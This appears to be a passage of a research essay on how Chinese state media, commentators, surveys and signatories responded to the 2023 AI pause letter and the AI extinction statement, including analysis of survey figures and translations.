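Gong's column shows the clearest sympathy for the letter found so far in any central state newspaper, and the paper belongs to a ministry responsible for promoting AI. The column was still a signed opinion, not the ministry's. Gong called for AI laws and regulations "before it's too late", which is easier for a government to accept than a halt to training. The internet regulator had published draft rules on generative AI two days earlier, but Gong mentioned neither the rules nor China. Every company, expert and example in the column is foreign, so Gong could support the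 letter's spirit without asking any Chinese laboratory to slow down.

The fullest Chinese-language case for the pause in a state newspaper appeared on 12 May, more than six weeks after the letter. In the Shanghai daily Wenhui Bao, 沈 (2023) (Shen Qiusha) interviewed Zeng Yi, a Chinese signatory. Zeng argued that a pause was necessary because people had started to experiment too aggressively and before they were ready for the risks, but that six months would not be enough. The newspaper itself did not endorse the pause.

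On 7 April, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua, a state university, published a neutral account of the letter as a bilingual vocabulary lesson. The lesson drew on British and American reports and had entries for "moratorium" and "pump the brakes". It included the letter's request for governments to step in. The introduction said that it would be very hard to persuade the wider technology world to pause, and that quick government action was unlikely. The center is not state media, but the lesson is another sign that institutions under the state felt free to discuss the proposal in Chinese.

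### The April warning about hype

On 10 April 2023, a commentary in the Economic Daily, a newspaper affiliated with China's cabinet, warned of "signs of a valuation bubble" after shares of Chinese companies connected with ChatGPT-like technology soared. Gordon (2023) covered it for Fortune in *Beijing state media warns against 'excessive hype' around A.I*. The commentary was about the stock market, though some English headlines that month could give the impression that Beijing's newspapers had become cautious about AI itself.

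*China AI Stocks Tumble in Shanghai, Shenzhen on Bubble Warning* (Zhang, 2023) reports that the Economic Daily calculated that the sector's shares had reached 136 times earnings by 6 April, although many of the companies were losing money and some had made no significant technical breakthrough. The newspaper asked government departments to watch the market more closely and crack down on manipulation. *China AI Stocks Sink on Call for Beijing to Rein In Bubble* (Bloomberg, 2023) adds that it told companies to develop the capabilities they advertised and investors to stop speculating. Its complaint that much of what investors were paying for did not work yet was nearly the reverse of the pause letter signatories' fear that AI was becoming too powerful.

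Reuters' *Chinese state media, AI companies warn of risks in ChatGPT stock frenzy* (2023) had already reported similar advice in the state press on 9 February, almost seven weeks before the letter became public. Two days after the Economic Daily's commentary, Zhang Zhouxiang wrote in China Daily that the fall in prices was a lesson for people who had wanted quick money, and compared the boom with those in blockchain and the metaverse. The column mentions neither the letter nor AI safety.

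The Economic Daily's commentary is an example of a central newspaper writing about AI with a clear official purpose. It appeared in Chinese, addressed government departments and asked them for specific measures. Investors understood this at once, and shares in iFlytek and 360 both fell by 10% that day, the most the exchange allowed. No known state media article on the pause letter, for or against a pause, took this form.

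Du and Zhou may well have believed the objections they made on 30 March, but they spoke for companies that were weeks away from a launch and had a great deal to lose if investors began to think AI development might stop. Since the start of February, iFlytek's shares had risen by 45% and 360's by 139%. On 9 April 360 announced that business customers could test its AI products from the 16th, and iFlytek planned to introduce a large model on 6 May.

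### The survey of 566 people

SCMP's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, however, reported that a group of experts in mainland China and Hong Kong supported the letter and considered the current rate of progress "too fast". Two research centres led by Zeng tried to measure how common this view was with a survey, which had 566 responses by 4 April, six days after the letter became public.

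*Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) describes an anonymous online questionnaire. One of the two centres behind it, CAIEG (the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance), is part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The other is CLAI, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence. Of those who answered, 27.39% supported the letter's proposed pause, and another 5.65% went further and wanted to pause research on all large models for six months. A further 30.57% were opposed, and 29.51% did not believe a pause would be effective.

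The centres add the first two figures together and compare 33.04% in favour with 30.57% against. The difference is 14 people, which chance alone could produce even in a properly random sample of this size. The result also depends on how one counts the people who thought a pause would not work. They might have welcomed a pause that everybody obeyed, or might have thought the idea foolish. It is safer to conclude that opinion among respondents split roughly into thirds.

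These four answers add up to 93.12%. The centres do not account for the other 6.88% (39 people), who may have skipped the question or chosen an option such as "don't know".

The results by field are better evidence of whether the industry was united. Among people who worked on large models, and among other AI researchers, more than 27% supported one of the two kinds of pause. The centres did not consider this significantly lower than in other fields, although respondents in psychology, the life sciences and the humanities were more supportive than those in AI and computer science.

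The centres give 45.71% both as the share of the pause's opponents who work on large models and as the share of large-model practitioners who oppose a pause. The second is almost certainly correct. The survey had 173 opponents, and no whole number of people out of 173 comes to 45.71% (79 would be 45.66%), but 32 out of 70 does. A group of 70 also fits the 81.43% of large-model practitioners who supported mandatory safety frameworks, which would be 57 people. The survey therefore probably included about 70 practitioners. Nearly half of them opposed a pause, and more than a quarter wanted one.

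Other figures should be read with the same caution. The centres report that every respondent in psychology and cognitive science supported mandatory frameworks, but there may have been as few as 17 of them. The centres also report that 0.15% of participants thought large models were dangerous as a tool of competition between nations, but 0.15% of the sample is less than one person.

The largest majority, 90.81%, agreed that an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large model used in social services. Among those who opposed the pause, 82.66% agreed. The centres take this as a consensus that such frameworks are the way to solve the problem. But the question was easy to agree with, since it mentioned no drawbacks and didn't specify what the framework would contain. If the Chinese questionnaire used *anquan* for "safety", some people may have been thinking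 of data leaks or banned content rather than loss of control.

In written comments, supporters of a pause mentioned models that nobody can explain, lack of control, misuse, unemployment and threats to human existence, and some worried about what to do if a model became conscious. Some opponents thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, or that development and governance should go forward together. Others thought a real halt was impossible, and one dismissed the call as "just a show", much as Founder Park had called it performance art. A few thought large models were overrated and did not deserve so much state investment.

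The survey's main weakness is that the centres do not explain how they found the 566 participants. They came from most provinces, but 92.05% had already heard of giant AI models, so they were not typical of the public. If the survey link circulated mainly among people who knew the two centres, whose leader had signed the letter, supporters of a pause were probably over-represented. The percentages are therefore an unreliable measure of Chinese opinion. They are still enough to refute the idea that the field was united against the letter, since refuting it requires only that a fair number of practitioners disagreed. However, the survey cannot separate company employees from academics, so executives may have been as united as China Daily suggested.

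### Elite students and American adults

A later survey had a clearer method and found less sympathy. Corvino and Li questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities between 18 and 20 April 2024 for *Survey* (2024), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington. They recruited through "Treehole" (树洞), online forums open only to each university's current students, and paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan. One question, inspired by the pause letter, was whether students would support a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI systems. They compared the answers with those from two American polls conducted in 2023 by the polling company YouGov and the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

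| Survey | Who answered | For a pause | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAI and CAIEG, 2023 | 566 people in China, mostly familiar with AI | 27.39%, plus 5.65% for all large models | 30.57% |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | 1,028 students at two elite Beijing universities | 35.16% | 43.29% |
| YouGov, 2023 | US adults | 58–61%, depending on the wording | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US adults | 51% | 25% |

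About a third of respondents in both Chinese surveys supported a pause. Opposition was much higher among the students, but part of the difference may come from the answers each survey offered. The Beijing centres let people answer that they doubted a pause would work, and nearly 30% did. The students could only agree, disagree or stay neutral, and a student who thought a pause was futile would probably have disagreed.

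The gap with the United States looks large, and some of it is probably real. Corvino and Li also found that 80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm. In a 2022 international Ipsos survey, 78% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, against 35% of Americans. But the polls on a pause covered different groups and used different questions. The American polls sampled adults in general, while the Chinese survey sampled students at the country's two most selective universities, many of whom could expect to benefit from AI. In at least one of the American polls, respondents were told that technology leaders had signed the letter, while the question Corvino and Li print does not mention the signatories. The students also answered about a year later, when, as Corvino and Li admit, AI safety was probably less fresh in their minds.

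The students were not very worried about extinction. Half thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, but only 17.32% thought it could eventually threaten the human race, and 63.71% disagreed. In YouGov's American poll, 44% thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. When students ranked possible causes of extinction, they put AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans also ranked AI last in the Rethink Priorities survey.

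The students' views on regulation were similar to those of the people who answered the 2023 questionnaire. Most (85.3%) wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 6.03% did not. Corvino and Li warn that people under an authoritarian government may give the answer they think is expected, and the students had to supply their WeChat IDs to get paid. This concern applies most to questions like the one about regulation, where the government's preference was well known. It applies less to the question about a pause, because state media had printed arguments on both sides, so students had no obvious official answer to repeat.

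## How Chinese media reported the extinction statement

The earliest dated Chinese coverage of the extinction statement is a single paragraph in English, published on 31 May 2023, the day after the statement appeared. It ran on TechNode, a commercial site that covers China's technology industry for English-language readers. The headline emphasized the Chinese signatories, and the text names only Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It mentions Altman and Hassabis only by title, as the chief executives of their companies, and omits Hinton and Bengio, who are at the top of the list of signatories.

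The Chinese names were easy to find on the Center for AI Safety's list, where Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua, comes directly above Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, another mainland academic, is now near the top too, but does not appear in an early copy. The three people TechNode named were probably the only prominent mainland signatories on the list on 31 May.

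TechNode left out the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Its paraphrase refers to AI "leading to global human extinction", using "global" to describe the extinction, whereas the statement used it to describe the priority. Readers learned that experts feared human extinction, but not how high they ranked the danger. At just over 100 words, the item had little room for detail, but it included a sentence about an article on cross-cultural cooperation that Zeng had co-written in 2020.

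### The first reports in Chinese

The earliest report in Chinese with a firm date is Bove (2023), an article from the American business magazine Fortune that its Chinese edition, Fortune China, translated and put online on 3 June. The captioned photograph shows Altman, and the first paragraph says that more than 300 people, including Altman, signed the statement. The article then describes Hinton and Bengio as "godfathers" of AI. Neither the Chinese translation nor the English original below it mentions a Chinese signatory.

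Fortune China also reported objections to the statement. Some experts thought it counterproductive to discuss future extinction when misinformation and bias were already doing serious damage. Others suspected chief executives like Altman of raising the subject to distract people from those problems. The Chinese version keeps both objections but mistranslates one phrase. In the English version, AI is helping fake news to spread "just in time for a pivotal election year". In the Chinese, it promotes the "timely spread" (及时传播) of fake news, which makes the spread sound almost beneficial.

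At least one Chinese text, an undated blog post, was probably earlier. It says an important open letter came out "today" (今天), and refers to a proposal "last week" by Altman and two colleagues for an international AI regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both details fit a date of 30 or 31 May. The post calls Altman the "father of ChatGPT" and the signatories 350 "AI authorities". It complains that regulation and auditing had not kept up with the technology, and quotes no critics.

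No report on the statement has turned up from Xinhua, CCTV, The Paper, Caixin or the large technology accounts on WeChat for the period from 30 May to the end of June. This does not show that they ignored it, because agencies and newspapers around the world carried the story, and short news items from Chinese sites are hard to find three years later. No reports on the pause letter have turned up from Xinhua, CCTV or The Paper either.

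In Hong Kong and Macau, where the mainland's rules on reposting do not apply, English-language outlets could simply use foreign agency copy.

| Outlet | Date | Language | Signatories it names first |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNode | 31 May | English | Ya-Qin Zhang, Xianyuan Zhan, Zeng Yi |
| RTHK, Hong Kong | 31 May | English | Altman |
| Macau Daily Times | 31 May | English | Altman and Hinton |
| South China Morning Post, Hong Kong | Undated, refers to "Tuesday" | English | Altman |
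| Fortune China | 3 June | Chinese, with English below | Altman |

RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, published *AI poses 'extinction' risk, say experts* (2023) online at 10:59 on 31 May. It has the same opening as the Agence France-Presse (AFP) report in the South China Morning Post. Macau Daily Times' *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023), which ran in a section called "The Buzz", appears to be Associated Press copy. These reports show that the news reached Chinese territory within a day, but they provide very little evidence of what people on the mainland read or what any Chinese editor thought of the statement.

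### Whose extinction?

The 22-word English statement contains a phrase that is awkward to translate, "the risk of extinction from AI". The phrase does not specify who would become extinct, but English readers assume it means humans. The blog post translated it as 人工智能灭绝的风险. In Chinese, a noun directly before 灭绝 (extinction) normally names the thing that dies out, as in 恐龙灭绝, "the extinction of the dinosaurs". Read that way, the translated statement means that the world should prevent the extinction of artificial intelligence.

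Few readers can have been misled for long, because the same post later says that AI could "lead to the extinction of humanity" (导致人类灭绝). This phrase supplies what the translation lacked by stating that humanity would go extinct and that AI would be the cause. The slip also shows that searching the Chinese press for 灭绝 can reliably find articles about extinction, but not all of them will specify whose extinction they mean each time they use the word.

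Fortune China used 灭绝风险, "extinction risk", which avoids the problem by naming neither cause nor victim. Elsewhere, its wording was blunter than its English source. Where critics in the English article object to talk of "existential risks", the Chinese again uses "extinction risk". Researchers generally use "existential" more broadly, to include disasters that some people survive but from which humanity never recovers. The substitution makes the critics appear to attack the statement's own wording. Fortune China also translated "world-ending capabilities" as 灭世风险, "world-destroying risk". The blog post used the milder "threat to survival" (生存威胁) at the equivalent point.

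Both texts make the subject clear without relying on the ambiguous word *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", though it is part of the center's Chinese name. Fortune China adds the English name in brackets and describes the center as a non-profit research organisation.

The Chinese blog post preserves the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war better than TechNode's English does. It first translates the comparison in full, using 大流行病, the proper word for a pandemic. When it repeats the comparison, it uses the word for an epidemic (流行病) and calls AI a social risk "equal" (同等) to the other two. The signatories had said only that reducing the risk from AI should be a priority "alongside" them, which a person can sign without believing that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war.

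The exaggeration probably came from the New York Times. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) wrote that AI should be considered a societal risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". Roose also counted more than 350 "executives, researchers and engineers". The Chinese post lists the same three groups in the same order, so its author had evidently read the American report or a translation of it.

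### An American industry story

The borrowing matters because Roose and the center presented the signatories differently. The Center for AI Safety headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn" and put Hinton and Bengio before the company leaders. In the New York Times, Roose called the same people "industry leaders" warning about a technology "they were building". The Chinese blog post followed the newspaper, listing the three chief executives first and then adding that, "more importantly", Hinton and Bengio had signed. Fortune China did much the same with Altman. Of the mainland reports known so far, only TechNode's presented China as having a part in the statement.

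A Chinese editor who wanted to mention a Chinese scientist did not need special knowledge. The Australian broadcaster's report, ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, named Zeng alongside Hinton among the noted signatories. Zeng had also signed the pause letter, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records, so the name was not new to anyone who had followed the argument in the spring. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that studies extreme risks from AI.)

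The omission of Chinese signatories may have no political meaning. Fortune China translated an American article that contained no Chinese names. The blog post discussed only Western signatories in Chinese, but ended with the list of names in English, which included Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and Zhan. A professional mainland editor would have hesitated to print one entry on that list, which gives Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, as chair of a "National" institute. Mainland outlets normally avoid Taiwanese official titles or put them in quotation marks. Tang's entry was a reason not to reproduce the list, but it doesn't explain leaving out the three professors in Beijing.

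Foreign reporters could also miss the Chinese signatories. In *China, the West's AI Adversary, Joins Call for AI Oversight*, published in an American trade publication on 7 June, Yao (2023) wrote that this time China was joining the warnings, citing a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission held on the day the statement appeared. Yao named five signatories, none of them Chinese.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the history of the body that represents China in international work on AI safety, and lists the participation of high-level Chinese figures in the statement among the steps that led to the body's creation. If that is right, TechNode singled out the detail that would matter most in China, the names of the Chinese signatories. But its short item was in English, which most Chinese readers do not use for news.

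### Beside the pause letter

Much less Chinese coverage survives of the extinction statement than of the pause letter. Within five days of the letter's publication, at least two full Chinese translations and a long opinion article had appeared. China Daily and the Global Times had also reported Zhou Hongyi's objections, and a China Daily column had argued for a pause. The known mainland coverage from the first five days after the statement consists of TechNode's paragraph, the Fortune translation and, probably, the blog post.

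Some of that difference arises because coverage of the pause letter is easier to find. A full translation of the letter contains dozens of distinctive phrases, any of which will find it in a search, while a four-line report of the one-sentence extinction statement has almost none. Nobody has a reason to preserve such a short report, either. Article counts would therefore exaggerate the difference even if search engines indexed old Chinese news evenly, which they do not.

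Prominence is a slightly safer comparison because it depends more on the kind of item than on the number of items. State newspapers published signed or editorial opinion on the pause letter, including Gong's column in Science and Technology Daily and the long interview in Wenhui Bao. The only known equivalent in state media for the statement is a Global Times article by Zeng, a signatory. In March, South China Morning Post reporters covered Zhou's reaction and the Chinese experts who supported the letter, but for the statement the newspaper ran AFP's report and filed it under United States news.

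The tone was calmer than in coverage of the pause letter. No known coverage from June resembles Founder Park's description of that letter as "performance art". Altman had replaced Musk as the face of the story, so commentators could no longer joke that its central figure wanted to slow down OpenAI out of envy. Suspicion of motives continued in the charge that executives were using a distant danger to hide a present one. Fortune China attributed that charge to unnamed Western critics.

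The clearest difference from the reaction to the pause letter was the lack of known domestic critics. Within two days of the pause letter, Zhou, Du Lan of iFlytek and the physicist Jin Xianmin had all spoken against stopping or slowing AI. No Chinese executive or academic is known to have criticised the extinction statement in the month after it appeared. Agreement with the statement is an unlikely reason, because *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found existential concerns among an influential minority of Chinese scholars, which implies that most had not expressed such concerns.

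### Why nobody objected

Boredom may explain both the thin coverage and the silence. English-language journalists wrote as though their readers had heard such warnings before. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) called the statement "yet another warning", and Yao called it "yet another open letter". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, promised to explain what was different about this one, perhaps expecting readers to doubt that anything was.

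But these people all published the story, as did the main Western news agencies. Boredom could explain the Chinese record only if Chinese readers were more tired of the subject than American ones, and there is little sign of that. Wenhui Bao ran a long interview about the pause on 12 May, less than three weeks before the statement. The blogger recalled that the March letter had "swept the whole internet" (火遍了全网) and treated that as a reason to take an interest in the new one.

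The brevity of the statement explains more. A translation of the pause letter was long enough to run as an article, and several Chinese sites published one with little else in it, but a translation of the statement was only a sentence. The blog post made up for this by reprinting the whole pause letter underneath in Chinese, so most of its Chinese text was the old appeal, including the March total of 1,125 signatures, given as the number "at press time". Brevity can account for the missing translations and perhaps for the lack of long commentaries. But a short text is no obstacle to a short news report, and is arguably ideal for one. Brevity also cannot explain why company heads who had opinions about AI risk in March did not express them in June.

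A better explanation is that the statement did not call for a pause, which was what most of the objections in March were about. Bove noted that it set no specific goals beyond discussion. According to the English text on the Fortune China page, Hinton had refused to sign the pause letter because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". Two months later, Hinton's name was at the top of the statement's list of signatories. Hinton was not a Chinese executive and had become more outspoken after leaving Google, but the case shows that someone could reject the letter over competition with China and still accept the statement.

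Chinese companies could have found plenty to reject in the extinction statement, as Western critics did. Zhou had claimed in March that it was "too early to worry about the risks", which contradicts the statement more directly than it contradicts a pause. But while a moratorium threatened the products that 360 and iFlytek were about to launch, the statement didn't threaten any launch date, so an executive who disagreed with it could safely say nothing.

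At least one Chinese institution still expected readers to interpret the extinction statement as a demand. *Avoiding catastrophic risks for healthy development of AI* (2023), published on 5 June by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, defended the letter and the statement together as "not aimed at impeding the development of AI". Zeng directed the center, so this defense came from a signatory's side. It suggests that some people in China did not distinguish the two texts as sharply as the explanation requires.

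Chance also played a part in March, when the Boao Forum happened to put Du and other executives in front of reporters. Zhou's reactions allow a better comparison of the two documents, because Zhou responded to the pause letter on Weibo within about a day, without needing a press event. No post by Zhou about the extinction statement has turned up, though old Weibo posts are hard to search.

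## How the Chinese signatories were presented at home

About a dozen people who apparently worked in mainland China signed the pause letter or the extinction statement. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences appears to be the only one who signed both and the only one who explained the decision in a mainland newspaper. Some of the others appeared in a Hong Kong daily or in one paragraph on an English-language technology site, and the rest received no coverage.

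### Who signed

An early version of the pause letter's signatory list survives in a blogger's copy, Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). It has 1,341 entries, including some duplicates. The letter had 1,125 signatures late on 29 March and more than 1,800 on 31 March, so the copy probably dates from about 30 March. It lists five academics at mainland institutions: Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University, Zhang Yizhe of Nanjing University of Science and Technology, Jia Xiaoxuan of Tsinghua, Liu Hao of Zhejiang Lab (a research institute in Hangzhou), and Ilya Vinnikov, head of a neurobiology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It also lists the heads of two start-ups, Zhao Yaxiong of Tricorder Observability and Chen Yongli of Edgenesis. Zeng is missing, so he probably signed later, unless the institute was slow to add him.

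An entry on this list is weak evidence by itself that the person signed, because pranksters had added false names before the letter came out. The South China Morning Post (SCMP) identified Cai, Zhang Yizhe, Zhao and Chen as signatories. No similar confirmation has turned up for Jia, Liu or Vinnikov.

The copy lists people at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon but nobody at Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent or iFlytek. This is consistent with state media reports of opposition from Chinese companies. But the copy has less than a twentieth of the 31,810 signatures that the Future of Life Institute now shows, and Chinese engineers may well have signed later.

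An archived copy of the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories to the extinction statement, from 31 May, has Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and Xianyuan Zhan among its first thirteen names. Zhan, then an assistant professor at Tsinghua, is listed above Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The center evidently didn't rank people by fame alone, and may have wanted readers to notice the Chinese names. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, appears much further down.

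| Signatory | Post in mainland China | Signed | Chinese or Hong Kong outlets that named them as signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Both | Wenhui Bao, TechNode |
| Cai Hengjin | Professor, Wuhan University | Pause letter | SCMP |
| Zhang Yizhe | Associate professor, Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Pause letter | SCMP |
| Zhao Yaxiong | Chief executive, Tricorder Observability | Pause letter | SCMP |
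| Chen Yongli | Chief executive, Edgenesis | Pause letter | SCMP |
| Jia Xiaoxuan, Liu Hao, Ilya Vinnikov | Researchers at three institutions | Pause letter, unconfirmed | None found |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Professor and dean, Tsinghua University | Extinction statement | TechNode |
| Xianyuan Zhan | Assistant professor, Tsinghua University | Extinction statement | TechNode |
| Brian Tse | Chief executive, Concordia AI | Extinction statement | None found |
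| Jianyi Zhang | Professor, Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | Extinction statement, on the later list | None found |

The table leaves out a few signatories. Zhu Xiaohu, founder of the Center for Safe AGI, signed the pause letter without giving a location. The Center for AI Safety's current list of signatories to the extinction statement also includes Alvin Wang Graylin, the China president of the Taiwanese electronics company HTC. In Hong Kong, the engineer Alfonso Ngan signed the pause letter, and the philosophers Nathaniel Sharadin and Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen signed the extinction statement.

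### The interviews in Hong Kong

SCMP interviewed Cai on Sunday 2 April and published its article within three days. The most complete surviving text is a reprint in the Indian trade magazine Communications Today, titled *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*.

Cai thought the arrival of ChatGPT had disproved the argument that machines would never outsmart people, and that this would happen in years rather than decades. "You can't simply pray" that a stronger AI will still feel compassion for humans, Cai said, since ChatGPT had learned entirely from human language and could pick up humanity's bad nature along with the good. Cai proposed that people use the time they have left to evolve with AI "side by side in the metaverse" and coach it to be good. That is a reason to want more time, but it would presumably require a great deal of contact with the systems whose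 development the letter called for suspending.

Zhang Yizhe told SCMP that he had signed to support the letter's concerns about "security issues", though he did not agree with everything in it. He hoped for a better system to coordinate big companies' work on large language models. He expected GPT-4 and its successors to raise productivity and put many people out of work. Zhao worried that researchers were letting ChatGPT grade papers about chatbots, which meant that people had already begun to let AI judge human work.

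The University of Hong Kong, where Ngan was an associate dean of engineering, planned to ask students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it worked out a policy. "We're not banning this forever," Ngan said. The reasoning resembles the letter's, but the university's plan restricted the use of a finished product, while the letter called for a delay in training new ones.

The headline called these people "AI experts", although Ngan held a chair in materials science and Chen's company worked on the Internet of Things, which connects everyday devices to networks. None of the people quoted asked a particular Chinese company to stop training a model or said what the Chinese government should do, so they did not directly contradict the executives who had told China Daily that China must press ahead.

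No mainland report quoting any of the five on the letter has turned up, in Chinese or English. Mainland outlets could easily have found a local signatory, but even research institutes at Tsinghua named foreign ones. Tsinghua CISS's *【中国论坛热词解码】(第87期)专家呼吁暂停人工智能开发* (2023), the bilingual vocabulary lesson of 7 April, names only Musk in its introduction. In May the university's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) posted *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023), a short English item that identified Russell, a signatory from the University of California, Berkeley, as a member of the institute's academic committee. The item mentions no Chinese signatory.

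### The Wenhui Bao page

On 12 May Wenhui Bao, the Shanghai Party newspaper, gave most of its technology page to two pieces by the reporter Shen Qiusha. One was the interview with Zeng, with the question of why he had signed as its headline. The other was a longer feature on why the risks of AI were harder to handle than those of earlier technologies. The newspaper returned to the letter, which was more than six weeks old, because Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google at the start of the month.

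Shen first described Zeng as "the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi" (中国科学家曾毅), one of more than a thousand specialists and executives who had signed. Shen then listed his membership of UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics and his posts at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and asked why an expert in both the technology and its ethics had signed the letter. The question implies that signing needed an explanation and that Zeng was well qualified to give one. Nothing in the introduction suggests that signing was improper.

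Shen left out Zeng's membership of the national committee on AI governance, the post that tied him most closely to policymaking in Beijing. The omission may mean nothing, since Zeng has many titles and a newspaper has to choose among them. But without it, Zeng appeared to readers in Shanghai as an independent expert with international standing, and they had no particular reason to think the central government shared his opinion.

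Zeng's answer went further than most of the published comments from the Chinese signatories. He said that large models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that companies were all rushing to build them while few explained how they would prevent harm. He did not exempt Chinese companies, which Gong's column in April had left out. Zeng called the six months a suggested period worth trying, and said that even if it was too short, it would be much better than making no preparations. He considered the threat from AI as important as climate change and possibly more urgent.

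Shen and Zeng never discuss extinction in the interview. Shen asked whether humans could always control AI and keep it as a tool. Zeng replied that there was no choice, then talked about safety frameworks, testing and legislation. Much of the rest concerns everyday life. Zeng told anxious parents that a child with time to spare should study psychology or philosophy instead of hurrying to learn about AI, and he wanted cities to keep some places where nobody needed to use it. Someone who read only this interview would have concluded that he signed because of fake information, misplaced responsibility and a society struggling to keep up.

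Most of the reassurance in the feature comes from Liang Zheng, deputy dean of the Tsinghua institute that posted the item about Russell. He explained the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators cannot predict a technology's effects before it exists, but acting after it has arrived is often too late or too expensive. Liang said people had escaped the dilemma before by adapting as they went. Cars had brakes before they went on mass sale, and manufacturers were still adding safety features such as airbags a century later. He admitted that AI was different in that it was moving "too fast" (速度太快了).

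The car is a reassuring example because accidents happen one at a time and engineers can learn from each of them. Zeng argued for a pause because he thought preparation had to come first. If he was right that new risks could become real within weeks, a century of gradual improvements to cars is a weak precedent. Liang's own remark about speed supports the same conclusion, but Shen did not ask either of them about the disagreement.

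Liang also argued that governments had reacted quickly, and Shen added that China was roughly level with the European Union in legislating for generative AI. In Liang's view, the draft rules that China's internet regulator published on 11 April put a "halter" (笼头) on the technology in three ways: developers would need reliable sources of data, users would have to be told when AI had produced something, and those responsible would be liable for harm. According to one of the feature's subheadings, "we" have not been slow to fit the halter.

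None of those three measures would stop a laboratory from training a more powerful model, so they would not meet the letter's central request or Zeng's call for a pause. The rules would address some of the harms he described, particularly fake content, and they allowed Shen to end the discussion of regulation with something China was already doing.

Zhang Weiqiang, who led AI governance research at RealAI, gave the technical answer. He said the technology was not so frightening if people could identify what AI had made and tell the public accurately. RealAI, which grew out of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, detects AI-generated content and looks for weaknesses in large models. It sells detection, so it stood to benefit from Zhang's advice, but Shen described it as a "shield" against generative AI without commenting on its commercial interest.

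Zhang Weiqiang did concede one of the letter's main premises, that even the developers of a large model could not predict its output exactly and that its workings were a black box. RealAI had recently made an image model from Meta fail by adding a few deliberately misleading examples. The signatories saw such unpredictability as a reason to stop and think, while Zhang Weiqiang saw faults for engineers to fix.

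Shen does not consistently take either side. Directly after quoting Liang, Shen repeats Zeng's claim about risks becoming real within weeks, in nearly the same words but without attributing it to Zeng. But Shen also makes the letter seem milder than it was. Shen quotes its question about nonhuman minds that might surpass and replace people, then contradicts it by telling readers that a careful reading shows the signatories were not worried about AI overtaking human intelligence. According to Shen, they were afraid that AI would take away the meaning of human existence and break up social relationships.

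Zeng appears in the feature as a source of reassurance. Shen quotes his view that ChatGPT only processes information in a way that looks intelligent, has no concept of "I", and cannot really understand emotion. Soon afterwards, Shen reports that many technical people consider the situation far from critical because large models have not touched the foundations of human thought. But Zeng believed that a machine's lack of understanding could make it dangerous, as he explained in another newspaper three weeks later.

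Overall, the page gives more space to optimism and ends with Liang. But Zeng had his own interview, and neither Liang nor Zhang Weiqiang rejected the pause in the remarks Shen printed. The bluntest criticism of the pause came from Hinton, who had told an audience on 3 May that stopping AI development was naive. The editors may have been cautious, but they did not look for a Chinese expert to rebut Zeng by name.

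### Zeng's article in the Global Times

On 4 June, five days after the extinction statement appeared, the English-language Global Times published an article by Zeng defending both texts, headlined "Global AI regulations needed urgently to ensure future human safety". The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directed, posted it under his own title, "Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI".

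Zeng's title makes preventing catastrophe a condition for development, and "healthy development" is a stock phrase in Chinese policy documents. The newspaper's title omits development and demands regulation, a word that does not appear in the text on the center's website. Zeng proposed that developers release safety solutions, researchers run extreme tests, and all countries join a "Global AI Safety Committee". He did use the word "urgently", but about risks from present-day AI. An editor probably wanted a plainer and stronger headline, which made a state newspaper sound more alarmed than its contributor. That is hard to reconcile with an instruction to play the subject down, at least for foreign readers.

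Zeng wrote that the two texts were "not aimed at impeding the development of AI" but at finding a steady and healthy path for it. This description fits the extinction statement, which did not ask for a halt to any work, better than the pause letter, which was meant to delay the most powerful systems. Zeng had told Wenhui Bao in May that such a pause was necessary, but his June article defended the letter without repeating its demand.

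The article describes two ways AI might threaten human survival. In the familiar long-term scenario, artificial general intelligence, or a superintelligence beyond it, might see humans the way humans see ants and compete with them for resources. Zeng attributes this fear to "many" people and gives it only a few lines. He thinks there may be time to deal with it if research starts now.

He considers the short-term route more pressing, and it does not require a very intelligent machine. Today's AI makes mistakes that people cannot predict, because it does not understand what humans are or what life and death mean. If it endangered human survival, it would not realise this, and the people in charge might notice too late. AI could also exploit human weaknesses by deepening hostility and prejudice between groups, or kill directly as part of an autonomous weapon. Malicious users could make all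 of this worse, and networks could spread the damage around the world.

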